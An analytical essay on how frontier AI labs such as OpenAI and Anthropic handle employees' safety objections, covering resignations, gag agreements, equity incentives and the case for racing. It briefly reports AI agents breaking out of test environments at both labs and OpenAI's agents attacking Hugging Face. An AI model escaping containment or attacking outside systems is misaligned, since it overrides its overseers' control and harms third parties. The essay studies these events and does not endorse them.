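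There are other explanations for the language. The three asked OpenAI to circulate the letter widely among its staff, and people trying to persuade their former colleagues would be unlikely to begin by insulting the company. Employees accused of breaking trust also have a reason to stress their loyalty. All three had long careers in AI safety that began before they joined OpenAI, which is better evidence that they meant what they wrote.

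The researchers' devotion did not protect them from dismissal, and it may have led them to expect more trust than they had. Both sides spoke of trust but meant different things by it. OpenAI meant that it must be able to rely on employees not to share information improperly. The researchers meant that people who work on dangerous systems must be able to talk frankly with one another and with outside experts. These two kinds of trust rarely conflict in a small start-up where everyone knows everyone, but they often will in a company with thousands of employees and valuable secrets.

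### Objectors who stayed

Nearly everyone in these cases left or lost their job, but the public record probably exaggerates how often objecting at OpenAI ends a career, because people who persuade a manager to add a week of testing rarely write about it publicly. Aaronson's blog is the only reason the public knows that he stayed after the Superalignment team broke up and planned to spend his remaining months on safety work, including a way to mark text as written by AI.

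According to the three researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Far more people signed than have resigned in protest, and there is no report that the company dismissed anyone for signing. But signing may not have taken much courage, because Altman has also backed a plan for the industry to slow down.

A low number of public resignations can also be misleading. Suppose staff at each of two labs raise 100 safety concerns a year, and the better lab acts on 60 of them while the worse one acts on 10. If one in ten of the people whose concerns aren't acted on resigns publicly, outsiders will see 4 resignations at the better lab and 9 at the worse one, but none of the concerns that either lab acted on. Now suppose staff at the worse lab are more afraid, and only one in thirty of those people resigns publicly. The worse lab will then have 3 public resignations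 and look like the safer place to object.

Even one person's silence is hard to interpret. On 10 September 2026, Robinson advertised on X for an editor to work on safety transparency at OpenAI. Less than four weeks later, he had left and called the company's culture broken. He may have changed his mind during those weeks, or he may have had doubts for years while recruiting others to help.

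## Does dissent fare better when safety is the mission?

Jan Leike and John Schulman both moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers had founded with safety as its main purpose. If a safety mission makes a lab better at hearing objections, the difference should be easiest to see at Anthropic.

### Why the founders left OpenAI

Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI while it built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. He left in December 2020, and several colleagues left around the same time. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei said the disagreement was about how to do things like taking investment and selling AI carefully and honestly. He denied the common assumption that they objected to Microsoft's investment or to selling AI at all, pointing out that he had helped turn GPT-3 into a product. He added that arguing with someone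 else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

This dispute was more about how to run a lab than about any one release, so it only partly fits the definition of safety dissent. His advice is also odd coming from someone whose own employees may disagree with him. An Anthropic researcher who followed it literally would argue about the length of a test but resign if she came to doubt the company's direction.

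Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) gives a more positive reason for founding the company. He had wondered whether to work on AI at all, and concluded that the danger depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it, so a careful company could reduce the total risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". Both accounts come from Amodei, years after the founding, and would help him recruit staff and investors.

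### The argument for being at the front

Amodei's reasoning also keeps many worried people in their jobs. It holds that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better for careful developers to be at the frontier than to leave it to others. This argument depends on at least five premises.

| Premise | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Others will build powerful AI whether or not this lab does | Rivals slow down when the leader does, or governments enforce a limit |
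| This lab is much more careful than its rivals | Outside evaluators find the same failures at all of them |
| A careful leader makes rivals more careful | Rivals copy its products but not its safeguards |
| This benefit outweighs the harm from speeding everyone up | Rivals cut their testing to catch up |
| The lab will stop if the danger becomes too great | It loosens its limits whenever they would cost it the lead |

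The political scientist Dave Karpf disputes the first premise in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), arguing that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable because regulation changes what companies find profitable. Amodei partly agrees. He thinks a full stop is infeasible, but his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), proposes that companies and governments slow down together. Karpf reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. If they meant it, the race is less inevitable than the argument assumes.

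Amodei's evidence for the third premise comes from hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates do so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice to seem like a good fit for Anthropic.

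Outside evaluators are a more visible example. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them, and OpenAI announced its own agreements with evaluators in November. But AI agents had just broken out of test environments at both companies, so each had a reason to act regardless of what the other did.

Amodei concedes that the fourth premise is a problem, because being ahead makes a company more influential but also "accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record shows that the influence has been worth the acceleration. Mowshowitz thinks it isn't worth it if even the most careful lab falls far short of what safety requires, especially since Amodei says a company can also influence its rivals from second place.

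### How an objection to racing becomes a reason to race

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is R if a less careful lab leads and C if the careful lab does. By joining the race, the careful lab has a chance p of taking the lead, but it also speeds everyone up, which adds a risk a. Joining makes the world safer if:

p × (R − C) > a

Suppose R is 20%, C is 12%, p is 0.3 and a is 2 percentage points. The left side is then 2.4 points, so the lab should race, though only just. Now suppose employees raise three different objections, and each is right.

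| Objection | New values | Benefit | Added risk | Still race? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is twice as dangerous as we thought | R = 40%, C = 24%, a = 4 | 4.8 | 4 | Yes |
| We are cutting corners too | C = 18% | 0.6 | 2 | No |
| Our launches make rivals hurry more than we thought | a = 3 | 2.4 | 3 | No |

The most frightening objection does not change the decision. It even makes leading more valuable, because a careful lab has more danger to prevent. The other two objections are less dramatic, but each reverses the conclusion. Staff who accept this argument can therefore talk freely about extinction and still find it hard to discuss whether their own lab's launches make extinction more likely.

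Managers can also use the argument to answer a complaint about a particular test. Suppose an engineer says competition has left her one week for a test that needs six. Her manager can agree and conclude that the lab needs a bigger lead so that it has time to be careful later. If getting that lead means releasing the next model sooner, her complaint becomes a reason to rush testing again.

Amodei used similar reasoning in a memo to staff that WIRED published in July 2025. Although he had worried about enriching authoritarian governments, he wrote that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states because staying at the frontier would be much harder without their money. That dispute was over funding, but the need to stay at the frontier can also justify shorter safety tests.

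The argument may still be right. Several other companies would be building powerful AI today if Anthropic had never existed, and refusing to work at any of them does not stop them. Amodei also has a reasonable answer to people who wanted a pause in 2023. He writes that the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and the labs have the newest ones. If he is right, employees who stay for this reason have understood their situation rather than deceived themselves.

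However, the calculation compares racing only with staying out, when a lab could also put its effort into getting everyone to stop.

Los Alamos shows how a good argument can outlive its premises. Joseph Rotblat left once the fear of a German bomb had gone, but nearly everyone else stayed. People can protect themselves against this by deciding in advance what would change their minds. One employee who joined Anthropic in 2021 has said in an online discussion that they would quit if the company crossed any of the lines they had written down. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, but that sentence does not specify what evidence would persuade it. (Anthropic's scaling policy, which ties safeguards to a model's abilities, is an attempt to settle some of this beforehand.)

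### Coxon leaves and Hubinger stays

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in a series of posts on X. He worked on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of data, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". According to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), the first post had 169 million views within five days, compared with about 6 million for Leike's resignation from OpenAI.

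His claims were narrower than his most famous phrase suggests. He thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate given the pressure on it, but as Stanciuc (2026) stresses in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he did not call it fake. He said researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its rivals, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead.

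Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he had seen little of how it handles objections. But he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes it hard to argue that he was after money, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day, writing "Jacob is correct here." He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". All three were still employees, and there is no report that Anthropic punished any of them. A few days later, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than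 he disagreed.

Hubinger and Coxon therefore held similar views of the danger but drew opposite conclusions about where to work. Besides judging the danger, an employee has to decide whether the lab reduces it and whether she can do more inside the lab than outside.

Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, had left Anthropic that February with a letter that is harder to classify. His warning, quoted in Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*, covered AI, bioterrorism and other crises. But he wrote that he was proud of his work and had achieved all he had hoped to at the company.

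### Free speech, or speech that changes nothing?

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Hubinger, a senior employee, wrote in a post that the company had no plan for the central problem in his field. Few companies would welcome such a post at such a time, so it is good evidence that some people at Anthropic can say alarming things without fear.

But it is weak evidence that they can say anything they like. Hubinger's post resembles the first objection in the table, which leaves the case for racing intact. The post may even help the company recruit, because candidates who fear AI can see that its leaders take the fear seriously. Hubinger also did not ask Anthropic to cancel a model or delay a launch. A harder test would be how the company responded to an employee who posted that the next release was unsafe and that Amodei should stop it.

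That summer, 1,171 employees of frontier labs had made a more specific request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed. An employee takes little risk by signing alongside a founder. The statement also asked nothing of the signers' own employers, on the grounds that competition discourages any company from slowing down alone.

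Amodei's responses to this statement and to Coxon show which requests he could accept.

| Request | Amodei's position |
|---|---|
| Find ways to slow development at every lab (staff, July) | He agreed in September and proposed principles for a law in November |
| Perhaps ban improvements to models for a time (Coxon, September) | He said slowing down "does not mean halting model training" |
| Do not leave such a decision to a private company (Coxon, September) | He admitted outside evaluators and asked for legal speed limits, but Anthropic still sets its own pace for now |

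paddo concludes that Amodei shared Coxon's diagnosis and prescribed the opposite, so that agreeing "cost nothing and changed nothing". That goes too far. Evaluators with access similar to an employee's can find things a company would like to hide, and Amodei promised to admit them whether or not his rivals did.

It is still hard to show that dissent caused the promise. His essay came out four days after Coxon resigned and borrowed its central phrase from the staff statement, but he gave two other reasons for changing his mind: the growing speed of AI research and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April, and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. The move began before either public protest, and may have been a response to private warnings, the incidents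 themselves, or both.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz finds the record mixed, with some good decisions that required sacrifice, some bad ones, and some where the company had little choice. Even the good decisions may not have resulted from anyone's objection, since a chief executive who already shares his staff's fears may act on them before anybody complains.

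### Should they leave?

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, published an open letter titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. In it he admits that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the possibility of his life's work doing harm. He is describing in himself the self-deception that Hirschman predicted.

He granted that employees have real reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thought safety work at the labs was not slowing the race enough, and sometimes conflicted with the labs' main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected each American company's claim that it must develop the technology first because no one else would use it morally. He quoted Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted the race as a fact and tried to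 make their own part of it as safe as possible.

Bengio runs LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safe AI and needs researchers, so he was recruiting as well as warning. Recruiting doesn't make his warning wrong, and LawZero's openings give people who leave somewhere useful to go.

One reply is Hirschman's point that exit removes the people most likely to object. How much this matters depends on how often the lab acts on their concerns. Suppose 20 safety researchers raise 40 concerns a year, and half of them leave. If the lab acts on half of all concerns, the departures mean 10 fewer changed decisions a year. If it acts on one in a hundred, they mean one fewer every five years, and the researchers would probably do more good elsewhere. Employees can estimate that rate from their own experience, but Bengio could not see it from outside, and neither can those who urge them to stay.

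The effect of a departure also depends on who leaves. Coxon, who quit Anthropic, helped make its models more capable, while Hubinger, who still works there, studies how to keep them under control. The argument that departures leave a lab with fewer people to raise safety concerns applies much better to Hubinger's job than to Coxon's, although a pretraining researcher like Coxon may also be the first to notice something strange in a new model.

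Employees who don't want to stay silent or resign can threaten to resign unless their demands are met. This worked for Rabi and Bacher at Los Alamos and for OpenAI's staff in November 2023. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* made no such threat. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers as leading a rebellion within their companies, but they have limited bargaining power if they will stay whatever happens. Someone who believes that no other lab can be trusted is in an especially weak position, because managers know she sees no better place to work.

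### A dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, a week after Anthropic's shares began trading, a disagreement about its ultimate goals became public. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some people at the company thought humanity should eventually let superintelligent AI make some of its decisions. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, argued for keeping people in control.

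Amodei replied on X the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will (Castro, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026). He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He opposed letting AI govern but often favoured letting it do tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Ya Libnan, *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI*, 2026). He also accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning, according to Mills' follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026).

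He was answering a journalist and his competitors. What he told the employees who hold the view is not public. He talks to the whole company every two weeks, so he probably answers most internal disagreement where outsiders can't hear it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his post did not address his own earlier remarks on the subject.

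In this episode the boss, Amodei, publicly took the more cautious side, so any staff who defer to him would become more careful about handing power to AI. But his distinction is hard to apply when AI helps build its successor. The Straits Times also reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September and speeds up work on the next model. Writing code is a task, yet if AI does most of the work of building the next AI, people may lose control without anyone having decided to hand it over. Amodei has said that such self-improvement may need limits. If an engineer objected that Anthropic had already let it go too far, her objection would test whether the company listens to dissent, because accepting it would slow the company's research.

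### What the mission changes

A safety mission probably does make it less risky for employees to raise concerns. Hubinger was able to say publicly that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence, and its chief executive then said much the same as the man who had resigned. OpenAI has also tolerated general warnings, including Miles Brundage's. Its dismissals of October 2026 arose from a dispute over the handling of sensitive information, and no comparable dispute at Anthropic has become public. Anthropic may therefore be more tolerant than OpenAI, or it may not yet have faced a similar dispute.

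The evidence that a safety mission makes a lab more likely to act on dissent is weaker. Anthropic has accepted outside scrutiny and moved engineers to security, but none of these episodes shows an employee's objection leading the company to hold back a model while its rivals went ahead. Its founders argue that holding back alone is often a mistake because it would give the lead to somebody less careful.

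An employee who thinks Anthropic is making the AI race more dangerous is in a harder position than she would be at a company that openly put profit first. There, she could say that the company was neglecting safety, and colleagues who cared about safety would be on her side. At Anthropic, she has to tell those colleagues that their reason for being there is wrong.

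## Could money, contracts and competition explain the silence instead?

An Anthropic researcher who keeps a doubt to herself may be protecting the mission, her shares, or her standing with her manager. People also keep quiet at companies with no grand mission or revered founder, so we need to know roughly how much silence is ordinary before blaming the mission or the founder for it.

### Silence at ordinary firms

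Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* and asked whether they had ever felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. Thirty-four (85%) said yes. The most common reason was fear of looking like a complainer or troublemaker. Others didn't want to damage a relationship or thought nothing would change, and fewer mentioned punishment such as losing their job.

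The 85% figure is the share of employees who withheld at least one concern, not the share of concerns they withheld. Many of those concerns were about pay or a colleague's competence, which are not much like a warning about a dangerous product. But the interviews show that employees can stay silent without any special cause.

Software engineers often can't do much about their ethical concerns at work. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21 about such concerns, which ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Many had tried to fix the problem, but visas, the need for a salary and their employers' incentives limited what they could do. The researchers concluded that even fairly powerful engineers often lacked the power to resolve their concerns. The participants all had concerns to report, so the study doesn't measure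 how common such concerns are.

### What lab insiders tell researchers

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a marketing-style statistic from October 2026. In a survey by Movchan Agency, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky. The figure is less alarming when compared with the 2003 interviews, where it was 85% in ordinary firms. The two questions differ, however, and the 82% would include an engineer who said nothing about an exaggerated sales claim. "AI workers" can also include many people outside the frontier labs.

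Of those asked why they had stayed silent, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% cited fear of losing equity. Neither reason has much to do with devotion, although people tend to choose from the reasons a survey offers.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, has interviewed current and former insiders at frontier labs. According to AIWI's *AI Companies*, a large share of them did not know about or understand their company's system for reporting concerns. Some thought a report would be useless or make their working life harder. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed, and people with a grievance are probably more willing to talk to a whistleblowers' group. Still, employees who don't know where to report a concern may stay silent regardless of how they feel about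 the founder.

AIWI and Coventry University have also designed an anonymous survey for staff at six labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. AIWI screens out impostors with questions that only insiders should be able to answer. Every question is optional, even the one about who the employer is, and AIWI does not compare companies. Both choices should make people more willing to answer, but they also mean the survey can't show whether employees speak up more at one lab than another.

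*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that employees feared executives would choose profits over safety. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described similar worries more than two years earlier. These news reports show that some people have concerns, but not how many of their colleagues disagree.

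### The agreement that OpenAI's leavers signed

In May 2024, the week that Jan Leike resigned, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an unusually strict agreement. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her account. The agreement barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign could lose vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out that the ban covered criticism based entirely on public facts, so it did more than protect trade secrets.

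Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed by the clause and "did not know this was happening".

Documents leaked to Vox made that harder to believe. The blogger Hasnain quotes a termination letter that required a departing employee to sign within 60 days to keep any vested units, OpenAI's equivalent of shares. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the letter. Vox also found two cases in which the departing employee had only a week to decide. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that Altman's signature was on documents that put former employees' equity at risk. Executives sign many documents they haven't read closely, so this doesn't prove that he knew about the clause. Kwon told staff that the clause had been there since 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

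Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that on 23 May OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel their vested units, released most of them from the ban on criticising the company, and apologised. The release did not cover those whose agreements also barred OpenAI from criticising them. Ilya Sutskever's agreement was apparently of this kind, which may help explain why he left so quietly.

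Because OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement was secret, the silence of former employees between 2019 and May 2024 is unreliable evidence about dissent. Outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee who said nothing bad about the company was content or had signed the agreement.

The reversal was also a rough natural experiment. By one estimate, more than 500 people had signed. If the ban was the main thing keeping them quiet, many should have spoken up once OpenAI lifted it, but few did at the time. Twelve days later, 13 people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven were former OpenAI employees, about 1.4% of 500. The experiment is far from clean, since ordinary confidentiality rules still applied and many of the others may have had no complaint. Still, it suggests that the ban was holding back fewer people than had agreed to it.

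The signers asked labs to stop banning criticism about risk, to support open discussion and to set up a way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts anonymously. They also asked labs to protect people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the dangers of AI are not yet illegal.

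All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, while five of the seven former ones gave their names. The only current lab employee to sign by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. This pattern fits fear of losing a job better than admiration for Altman, because someone in awe of him would be unlikely to sign at all.

In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate whether the company's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. US Senator Grassley (2024) then wrote to Altman asking whether OpenAI had changed the agreements, how often employees had asked to give information to federal authorities, and whether the company had let them.

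These agreements restricted what people could tell outsiders. They can't explain why an engineer says nothing to her own manager.

### Unsold shares

Lab employees usually earn their shares over several years. At a private company, they can then sell them only when the company allows it, as OpenAI was about to do in November 2023. A dismissed employee loses the shares she hasn't yet earned, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will. The expected price of an objection is:

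price = chance that objecting costs her the shares × value of those shares

Suppose an engineer has $3 million in shares still to earn and $2 million that she has earned but can't yet sell.

| Objection | Chance of loss | Shares at risk | Expected price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo to her manager | 1% | $3 million | $30,000 |
| Public criticism while employed | 30% | $3 million | $900,000 |
| Public criticism after leaving, under OpenAI's old terms | 50% | $2 million | $1,000,000 |

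The percentages are invented, but the gap between a memo and a public statement is probably real. Money is a strong explanation for why so few employees criticise their lab in public, but a weaker one for why they stay silent in meetings. As the shares rise in value, employees have more money to lose by dissenting internally or publicly, even if managers become no less tolerant.

Colleagues have shares too. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests that staff may censor themselves when a release or a rise in the company's value rewards everyone. Suppose 5,000 employees hold shares worth an average of $2 million each, and a warning that delays a launch cuts the share price by 2%. The average employee loses $40,000, and together they lose $200 million. Someone considering such a warning can expect her colleagues to resent it, so she may stay silent even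 if no manager threatens her.

Wealth can make dissent easier once people have sold their shares. An engineer with $5 million in the bank can more easily afford to resign than one with $5 million in unsold shares. So a share sale could lead to more objections, even though the prospect of one discourages them.

When Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, he risked about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*:

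$2 million / 0.85 ≈ $2.35 million

If he had lost it, the family would have had about $350,000 left. Jacob Coxon likewise gave up his unvested Anthropic shares. Their behaviour is much easier to explain by great concern about the danger than by money. In both cases, mission fervor seems to have produced dissent.

### Google and xAI

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's AI ethics team. With several co-authors, they wrote a paper warning that large language models absorb prejudice from training data, use a lot of energy and produce fluent text that readers may mistake for understanding. Gebru's manager approved the paper, but executives then blocked it. Gebru set conditions for staying, and that December Google announced that it had accepted her resignation. She says the company fired her. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell, who had been searching her work email for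 evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said Mitchell had moved confidential files out of the company.

Much of the paper was safety dissent, since it argued that a technology Google was developing would do harm. But the dispute also involved an angry email Gebru had written to colleagues about Google's treatment of women and minorities. The company cited that email when she left.

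Google's founders had given up their executive jobs a year earlier, and few people saw its advertising business as a mission to save humanity. Competition was also weaker because ChatGPT's release was still two years away. A company can therefore shut down an unwelcome objection without mission fervor, a charismatic leader or strong competition. The later dispute over Mitchell's files resembles OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026, so arguments about confidential information also occur at companies without a grand mission.

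Public protest had some effect at Google. AIWI credits Gebru's case with an open letter that drew 7,000 signatures, an inquiry from Congress and changes to how the company organised its work on AI ethics. AIWI describes six cases of named whistleblowers, and the company changed something in all six. But AIWI chose these cases from more than 70, and a case that led to changes is easier to find than one that didn't.

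Google DeepMind has more of a mission than the rest of Google, and until August 2026 one of its founders ran it. Its record on dissent is mixed. Nanda signed the 2024 letter under his own name and kept his job. In the same year about 200 of the lab's employees signed a letter against military contracts, though they objected mainly to the customer. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports growing frustration among the London staff over legally binding limits on what they may say. These limits are another example of a contract restricting speech at a lab whose leaders talk openly about AI's dangers.

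xAI has an unusually prominent founder, but safety is not central to its mission. According to AIWI's collection of anonymous reports, the company had only two or three people working on safety for most of 2025 and did not act on the concerns they raised about child sexual abuse material. More than 30 current and former annotation workers separately reported that its chatbot, Grok, had produced such material when users asked for it.

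A former xAI employee told The Verge that "safety is a dead org" at the company. Half of its 12 founders had left by February 2026, but their departures are poor evidence of dissent because most of them left with thanks and good wishes, and the company was reorganising at the time.

The reports about xAI fit the idea that a dominant founder makes warnings useless, but they also fit the simpler explanation that a company with three safety staff has very few people to listen to a warning, let alone act on it. AIWI relied on public sources and did not ask the companies for their side.

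Six of the 16 anonymous cases that AIWI collected involve OpenAI, and five involve xAI. These counts can't be used to rank companies by how hard it is to object, because people at a more frightening company might not talk to a journalist at all. In one OpenAI case, the security team reportedly gave a special version of ChatGPT access to internal messages and email to help trace leaks. If employees believe this, fewer will rely on anonymity.

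### Why it is easier to ask a government

The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* was addressed to the US government, not to the signers' own employers. The signers included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stresses that it did not call for anyone to slow down yet. The signers wanted the option in case they needed it.

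An employee who asks her own lab to stop faces a different trade-off from one who asks every lab to slow down. Suppose an engineer has $2 million in shares and thinks the race carries a 12% risk of catastrophe. If only her lab stops, rivals take over most of its work, so the risk falls only to 11%, while her shares lose half their value. If every lab slows down, the risk falls to 4% and her shares lose a tenth of their value.

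| Request | Loss on her shares | Fall in risk | Price per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her lab stops alone | $1,000,000 | 1 point | $1,000,000 |
| Every lab slows down | $200,000 | 8 points | $25,000 |

On these figures, safety is 40 times cheaper when everyone slows down. She could prefer a collective slowdown without being greedy, because it also does much more good. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wrote beside his signature that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

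Asking the government to act is also socially easier, because nobody at the lab has to admit a mistake, cancel a launch or lose an argument with a colleague. The signers can keep believing that their own employer is the responsible one, and if nothing happens, the failure is the government's.

Employees could have challenged some practices at their own labs. In April 2025, according to the reports AIWI collected, OpenAI cut the time for safety tests of its main models from months to days. A researcher could sign the July statement without mentioning such practices.

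Competition limits what managers can do. Interconnects' *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism* argued in 2024 that labs were becoming ordinary technology companies because they needed investors to fund the next models, not because their staff had changed their beliefs. A company also can't lose more than everything it has, so in financial terms a global catastrophe is no worse for it than bankruptcy. Managers who cared only about money would therefore accept a 5% chance of catastrophe to avoid a 10% chance of bankruptcy.

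Most managers care about more than money, and competition can also be an excuse. If competition is the real obstacle, managers should readily accept objections that would barely hurt their lab in the race. OpenAI's ban on criticism didn't help it build better models, yet it lasted for five years and ended only after a journalist exposed it. Labs also sometimes put safety ahead of competition. Mills reports that OpenAI has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and that Anthropic delayed training a recent model to improve security.

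By the strict definition, *Pacing the Frontier* is barely safety dissent, because it objects to no particular decision, practice or product. An employee who signs after her chief executive may even be deferring to him. But a shared statement can make later dissent easier. John Schulman, now chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, signed because he thought it would create "common knowledge" that the labs might need to coordinate. OpenAI's chief scientist also signed, and an engineer who wants another week of testing can remind him of that.

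Competition can also leave an employee who is worried about safety with nobody to persuade. She could bring evidence to a boss who denied the danger, but more evidence won't help if he already agrees and says he can't slow down alone.

### What is left for mission and charisma

Ordinary fear of looking difficult can explain much of the silence in meetings. OpenAI's agreements help explain why so few of its former employees criticised it before May 2024, and unsold shares help explain why people at several labs still avoid criticising them in public. Competition helps explain why leaders who share a worry don't act on it. Mission and charisma therefore explain less of the silence than accounts of the labs as cults suggest, but it's impossible to calculate how much less because the causes affect one another.

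Suppose that, out of 100 dangers they notice, employees with neither valuable shares nor strong devotion to the company raise 50. With shares alone they raise 40, with devotion alone 45, and with both only 20. If we add the shares first, they account for 10 of the 30 missing objections, the drop from 50 to 40. If we add devotion first, the shares account for 25, the drop from 45 to 20. Both calculations are correct, so there is no single answer to how much of the silence is due to money.

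Money and mission could plausibly interact this way at a lab. An employee who would be ashamed to stay for her shares can tell herself that she is staying because her replacement would care less about safety. She may be right about the replacement. But the mission also gives her a respectable reason to do what pays best, and even she may not know whether the mission or the money matters more to her.

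Mission and charisma are easiest to see in people who act against their own interests. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth for a cause, to keep the right to criticise OpenAI. The researchers who resigned on the day the board dismissed Altman gave up their jobs before Microsoft had offered them new ones, apparently for Altman or for the company he had built. Although they acted in opposite directions, all of them would have kept quiet if money had been their main concern.

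Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 offers a way to test whether money or devotion explains the silence of employees who have stayed quiet. Once they are free to sell their vested shares, they will have much less to lose by objecting. More of them should complain or resign in protest in the following months if money has been keeping them quiet, but little should change if the reason is devotion. Some will leave because they are rich, so a researcher would have to count only the departures that come with a complaint.

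## Can rules and offices make a lab act on objections?

A lab can decide in advance who has to read a warning, who can stop a release, and what happens if nobody replies, even though it has little control over its rivals or the value of its shares. Max Weber thought that any organisation built around a charismatic leader would acquire offices and rules if it lasted, but he did not expect anyone to create them for the sake of dissenters.

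### How charisma turns into an office

Weber believed that charismatic authority exists in its pure form only at the start of a movement. It depends on the leader's continued success and does not pass automatically to a successor when he dies. The earliest followers have no salaries, ranks or careers. They live on gifts or plunder and do what the leader asks. Most people tire of this and want an income, a family and a secure position, so the leader's staff push for regular pay and fixed jobs while he is still alive.

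The need for a successor has the same effect. Followers can consult an oracle or look for someone with the right signs, as Tibetan monks do for a new Dalai Lama. The leader or his staff can name somebody, or his children can inherit his charisma. Charisma can also attach to an office, as when ordination makes a man a priest. Swatos, a sociologist of religion, explains that the office then lends sanctity to whatever its holder does, regardless of his moral character.

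Fixed offices give a dissenter rules to cite and someone other than the founder to complain to. But the movement also loses the power Weber saw in charismatic leaders to break with precedent, as Jesus did when he said "It is written, but I say unto you". A revered founder could cancel a profitable launch on his word alone, which a committee of people with careers to protect might not dare to do.

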